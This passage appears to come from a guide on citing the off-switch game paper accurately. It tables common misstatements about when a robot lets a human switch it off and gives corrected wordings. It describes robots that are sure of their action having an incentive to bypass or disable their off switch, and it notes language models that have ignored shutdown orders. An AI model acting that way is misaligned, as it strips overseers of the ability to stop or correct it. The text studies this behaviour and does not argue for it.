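| "The off-switch game proves that AI will resist being shut down." | Inverted | Theorem 1 | "In the off-switch game, a robot that is sure its action is good has an incentive to bypass a human who might stop it." |
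| "Robots that are unsure of their goals will let us switch them off." | Overstated | Theorem 2, and Neth's second hotel | "In a simple model, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good has an incentive to leave its switch working, if the human chooses well enough." |
| "A robot with a fixed objective always disables its off switch." | Too broad | Corollary 1 | "A robot that is sure its action is good gains by disabling the switch if the human might press it. One that is sure its action is bad has no reason to act at all." |
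| "The less a robot knows about our preferences, the safer it is." | Half right | Remark 2, and the calculations about designers | "With a rational human, more doubt gives the robot a stronger incentive to defer, but more doubt than the evidence warrants makes it less useful." |
| "A helpful robot always checks with a rational human first." | Wrong if the robot has private information | Garber and colleagues, file example | "A helpful robot loses nothing by checking with a rational human who knows what it knows, if waiting does no harm." |
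| "An uncertain AI will go on accepting correction as it learns." | Outside the model | The paper's conclusion, and Yudkowsky's sixth option | "An uncertain robot can have an incentive to defer in a single round. If it can learn in other ways, that incentive may disappear." |
| "In experiments, overconfident robots switched off their own off switches." | Wrong about the method | The paper's method, which was algebra and plots | "In calculations about an ideal robot, confidence in an action left little or no incentive to keep the off switch working." |
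| "Language models that ignore shutdown orders confirm the off-switch game." | Unsupported | Corollary 1, whose conditions nobody has checked in these models | "Some language models have ignored shutdown orders. Nobody knows whether they do so for the reason in the game." |

A sentence can pass some of the questions and still mislead. The sentence about fixed objectives is clear about the reward and is wrong only because it omits the human and whether the robot thinks its action is good. The sentence about the rational human is clear about how she reasons but omits what she knows.

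### Retellings that keep the conditions

The corrected wordings are longer than the sentences they replace. A writer short of space can still cite the paper accurately for its subject alone: "Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working." The word "when" makes clear that the answer depends on conditions, which "studied whether AI will resist shutdown" does not.

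The paper's introduction contains a good short summary. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is, so it has a positive incentive not to disable its switch, "provided **H** is not too irrational". This covers the uncertain reward, the human's reliability and the difference between an incentive and a prediction, and the same passage makes clear that the subject is a simple game. The summary leaves out other sources of information, which the paper's conclusion discusses. "Not too irrational" is vague, but Theorem 2 makes it exact for robots with normally distributed beliefs.

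With a little more room, a writer can give both sides of the result and all the main conditions:

"In a one-round model where waiting does no harm, a robot works for a person and can learn what she wants only from whether she lets it act or switches it off. If the robot is unsure whether its action would be good for her, it has an incentive to let her switch it off, as long as she chooses reliably enough and knows everything the robot knows. If it is sure the action would be good for her and thinks she might stop it, it has an incentive to bypass her."
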